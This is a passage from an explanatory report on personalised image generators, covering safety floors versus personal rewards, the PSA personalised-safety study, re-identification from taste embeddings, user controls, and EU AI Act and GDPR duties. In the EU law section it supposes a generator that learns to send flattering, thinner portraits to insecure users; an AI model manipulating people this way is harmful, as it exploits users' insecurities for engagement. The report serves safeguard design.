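A shared floor is the best choice for most image services, provided the developer sorts properties by whom they affect. The table shows one practical way to sort them.

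| Property | Whom it mainly affects | What should decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, lighting, style, composition | The user | Learned taste |
| Objects and facts in the prompt | The user | The prompt |
| Gore and frightening scenes | The user | A setting the user chooses |
| Race and sex of people, if the prompt leaves them open | The groups shown or left out | A shared default that the prompt can override |
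| Nudity of invented adults | The user and other viewers | The company's limit, then a user setting |
| Sexual images of real people without consent, child abuse material | Other people | Blocked for everyone |

### Keeping the floor outside the reward

Subtracting a penalty from the reward can fail to enforce the floor, because a strong personal taste can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the developer subtracts 3 points from any sexualised image that the prompt didn't ask for, and one user's fitted reward adds 4 points to such images. Those images still score 1 point higher than others. If the original generator makes them 1% of the time, their share rises to 36% at β = 0.25 under the formula for the best steered generator.

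A filter on the finished images is more reliable because a high score cannot override it, but more unwanted images still get through when the generator is steered. If the filter misses one unwanted image in 20, about 0.05% of the images that reach a user of the original generator are unwanted, compared with 2.7% for the steered generator. The developer should therefore remove the property from the personal reward as far as possible and also filter the results.

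### An experiment with personal safety limits

Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested thresholds that vary between users. Their system, PSA, learns from Sage, a dataset of 44,100 preference pairs and 1,000 simulated users. Sage covers ten categories of harmful content, of which PSA personalises seven: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexuality, shocking images and propaganda. Lei and colleagues left illegal activity, copyright infringement and political content out of the personalised training because they think the limits on these should be the same for everyone.

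They built and used the dataset as follows:

1. They gave each simulated user an age, gender, religion, and state of mental and physical health. GPT-4.1-mini then inferred which categories that user would ban or allow.
2. For each harmful concept, such as a riot, a language model wrote an unsafe prompt and a safe version of the same scene. Flux 1 made an image from each.
3. For the unsafe prompt, they labelled the safe image as preferred if the user banned the category, and the unsafe image as preferred if the user allowed it. For the safe prompt, the safe image always won.
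4. A language model converted a short description of each user's safety preferences into 4,096 numbers. As in PPD, new layers feed these numbers into the generator, and training adjusts only those layers.

The layers add about 6% to the time it takes to generate an image, and each user's numbers take up 16 kilobytes. The next table shows the results for Sage's unsafe prompts on Stable Diffusion XL. SafetyDPO is an existing method that applies the same limits to everyone.

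| Generator | Images flagged as inappropriate |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.0% |
| SafetyDPO | 46.5% |
| PSA, most permissive of five test profiles | 39.0% |
| PSA, strictest profile | 9.6% |

PSA clearly responds to the profile. But even with the most permissive profile, which bans only non-consensual content, PSA produced a third fewer flagged images than the original generator. Training probably made PSA somewhat more likely to avoid unsafe content in general, since the safe image is preferred in every pair with a safe prompt.

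PSA's images for the permissive profile also scored higher than the original generator's on two measures of visual quality. Lei and colleagues attribute this to relaxing over-cautious limits, but the original generator had no added safety training to relax. The improvement may instead come from training on images made by Flux 1, a better generator.

GPT-4.1-mini checked whether each image followed the user's profile by leaving out everything the user banned and including any allowed content the prompt requested. PSA's images passed 68.4% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the best alternative, which used a language model to rewrite prompts for SafetyDPO. For profiles outside the training data, the figures were 65.2% and 54.4%.

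PSA is therefore better than rewriting prompts, but it still fails about a third of the time. The strictest profile describes a five-year-old girl, and a broader classifier flagged 12.4% of the images PSA made for it. The rate was 35.2% for harmful concepts missing from the training data. These prompts were deliberately unsafe, so a child's ordinary requests should cause fewer failures. A children's service would still need a shared filter in addition to PSA.

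### Guessing someone's tolerance

PSA's test profiles show what can go wrong when a system infers people's limits from their circumstances. One describes a 35-year-old man with a hearing impairment and allows nearly everything. Another describes a 19-year-old Buddhist man with a visual impairment and bans hate, propaganda and violence. Poor hearing is no evidence that someone tolerates violent images. GPT-4.1-mini made these connections, and Lei and colleagues didn't check them with real people. Three experts reviewed 300 of Sage's image pairs, but they judged whether the unsafe images were really unsafe and whether the rewrites had removed the harm.

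Lei and colleagues also trained versions of PSA that left out part of the profile, using the older Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Information about the user | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 22.1% |
| Demographics and health only | 38.4% |
| Lists of banned and allowed categories only | 51.2% |
| Both | 64.3% |

The lists help more than the demographics do. Adding demographics to the lists raises the pass rate by another 13 points, but this is weak evidence that demographics would help real users. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the lists from those same demographics, so the demographics may only help PSA reproduce GPT-4.1-mini's guesses.

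Asking users what they want hidden is simpler and more accurate than inferring it. Suppose 70% of people with depression want a service to hide images of self-harm. A system that infers this from a diagnosis is wrong for the other 30%, and it has to hold a health record. A single question would give the right answer for nearly everyone without revealing the diagnosis. Lei and colleagues recommend that real systems rely more on explicit settings than on inference, with minimum limits that apply to everyone. Age is a partial exception, because a service can reasonably apply stricter limits to all children without guessing what each child likes.

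PSA treats hate and harassment as matters of personal sensitivity, but much of the harm falls on the people targeted. A user who tolerates racist caricatures shouldn't get more of them for that reason, so these categories belong in the shared floor. A museum or historian may still need such images, and the company could approve those uses separately.

### What four choices reveal

A record of someone's taste can also help identify them. Dang and colleagues trained a classifier to work out which of 300 users a PPD embedding came from. Each embedding was made from four choices. The right user was among the classifier's top 16 guesses 90% of the time, compared with about 5% for random guessing.

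Dang and colleagues present this as evidence that the embeddings capture differences between users, but it also means that removing a name from an embedding doesn't make it anonymous. Someone who obtained two embeddings of the same user, made from different choices, would find the right user on both lists of 16 about 81% of the time if the classifier's errors on them were independent. On average, fewer than one other person would also be on both lists.

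The test involved picking someone out of 300 known users, which is much easier than finding them among millions. The embeddings also include the prompts, which Pick-a-Pic's users wrote themselves, so the classifier may have identified people by their subjects more than by their taste. That would still be a privacy risk, because prompts can reveal a user's religion, health or sexual interests more directly than a liking for muted colour does.

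A developer should protect embeddings and fitted weights as carefully as the user choices they were derived from. They are small enough to copy easily; PAT's profile, for example, is only 50 numbers. The safest option is to keep the profile on the user's device and send it with each request, without the service storing it afterwards. If the service has to store profiles, it should keep them apart from names and payment details and use different identifiers for different products, so that a leak from one product doesn't expose the others.

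A service should ask for consent to each use of a person's data separately. Someone who agrees to personalised pictures hasn't necessarily agreed to let their choices train a model for everyone, or to let advertisers use their embedding. The service also shouldn't treat how people share information as a fixed preference, because personalisation may affect it. In a five-day trial with 992 people, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (*Tailored to you*, 2026) found that personalised language models changed how people shared information.

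Deletion is easy only if a user's choices stayed out of the shared parts of the system. For a new PPD user, the service can delete the four choices, the written profile and the embedding, because no other part of the system was trained on them. In PAT, Bai and colleagues also use people's choices to fit the shared weights and update the evaluator, so deleting a user's 50 weights leaves some of that user's influence behind. A developer could keep new users out of shared training unless they opt in, record whose choices went into each version, and leave out deleted users when training the next one. Users should be told how long it will take to remove their influence this way.

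### Controls for the user

The simplest control is a strength setting like the slider in ViPer. Salehi and colleagues found that values up to 1 kept images faithful to both the prompt and the user's taste. PAT could offer something similar by scaling the personal part of the weights:

λ = G + s × b_u

Suppose the shared weight on saturation is 1 and Tom's personal deviation is −1.5.

| Strength s | Tom's weight on saturation | Effect on his images |
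|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | More vivid, as the average user prefers |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Slightly more vivid |
| 1 | −0.5 | More muted, as Tom prefers |

With personalisation strength set to zero, Tom still gets pictures steered towards other people's taste, which suits him worse than no steering. The service therefore needs a separate switch to turn off the reward.

Visible criteria let users correct mistakes. In ViPer, for example, a user could delete "gloomy" from the list of liked attributes and expect brighter pictures. This works only if the system uses the edited list. PreferThinker also uses the user's past images, so it might keep favouring gloomy pictures after the word is deleted. The developer should generate images before and after an edit to check that the edit changes them. The system should also store the edit, or the next update could infer the same attribute from the user's old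 choices.

A reset should clear the choices, fitted weights, embedding and written profile together, because the system could use any one of them to rebuild the rest. The developer can test the reset by giving a reset account and a new account the same prompt and starting noise. If the images differ, the reset was incomplete. Some users will prefer to pause personalisation or clear only one project. For example, an illustrator who has finished a gloomy book may want to clear that project but keep other settings.

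Users also need to see what personalisation changed, and an unpersonalised image from the same starting noise would show them. PAT requires no extra image for this, because its search starts from the unpersonalised one. With PPD, the service can generate one more image by replacing the user's embedding with zeros. In the published formula, the added layers then contribute nothing, so the result is what the original generator would have made. Showing the comparison occasionally, and whenever the user asks, would let people notice a drift they might miss from one session to the next.

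### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act already sets some minimum limits. Article 5(1)(a) bans some manipulative AI systems. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's AI regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only when a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, and that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) describes an example from the Commission's guidelines, a video that flashes images too briefly for viewers to notice them consciously. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

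Most narrowing of taste would fall outside these bans. A generator that shows Maya more and more mist uses no obviously deceptive technique and is unlikely to cause her significant harm. Under Recital 29 of the Act, common and lawful commercial practices, such as those in advertising, aren't in themselves harmful manipulation. A system that learned to send flattering, thinner portraits to insecure users would be closer to a banned practice. Article 5(1)(a) might apply if the system deceived them and contributed to an eating disorder, but insecurity alone isn't one of the vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b).

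The European Union's ban on "nudification" is more specific. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added it to the AI Act, and it took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

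A company can break this rule without intending to produce such images. The ban also applies if the system's design makes them a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation lists suitable safeguards, including cleaning the training data, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. This matters for personalised rewards because Magid and colleagues measured a sexualised drift with PickScore. Their subjects were invented, but the same drift could produce illegal images in a service that also accepts photographs of real people. The developer should test personalised rewards with such photographs before release.

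A user's settings can't allow these images, because only the person shown can consent to them. The ban doesn't cover nude images of invented adults or cartoonish bodies, so companies still have to set limits for those.

Image generators must also mark their output in a machine-readable form, and personalising them to a user's taste must not change that mark. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), this rule took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

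The AI Act generally leaves data protection to other laws, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their preferences and interests, which closely fits a personalised reward model. A service therefore needs a legal basis, such as consent, and must tell users what it does with their data. If it relies on consent, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If it relies on its own legitimate interests, users can object, and it must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. A working unpersonalised mode makes it much easier to comply in both cases.

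Users can also ask a company to erase their data in many situations, including after they withdraw consent. The company's duty is fairly clear for a stored history or embedding, but less clear for shared parameters like those in PAT's evaluator, where much depends on whether anyone could still extract personal data from them.

The GDPR gives extra protection to data about religion and health, which are among the inputs to PSA's profiles. A company would usually need explicit consent to use such data in a profile. Article 4a, which the 2026 regulation added to the AI Act, allows companies to process the data without that consent in exceptional cases, but only to detect and correct bias. They have to show that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be enough, restrict access to the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. If the other conditions hold, a developer could therefore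 use data about religion to check whether a reward model works badly for some believers, but couldn't rely on Article 4a to guess which images a believer would want hidden.
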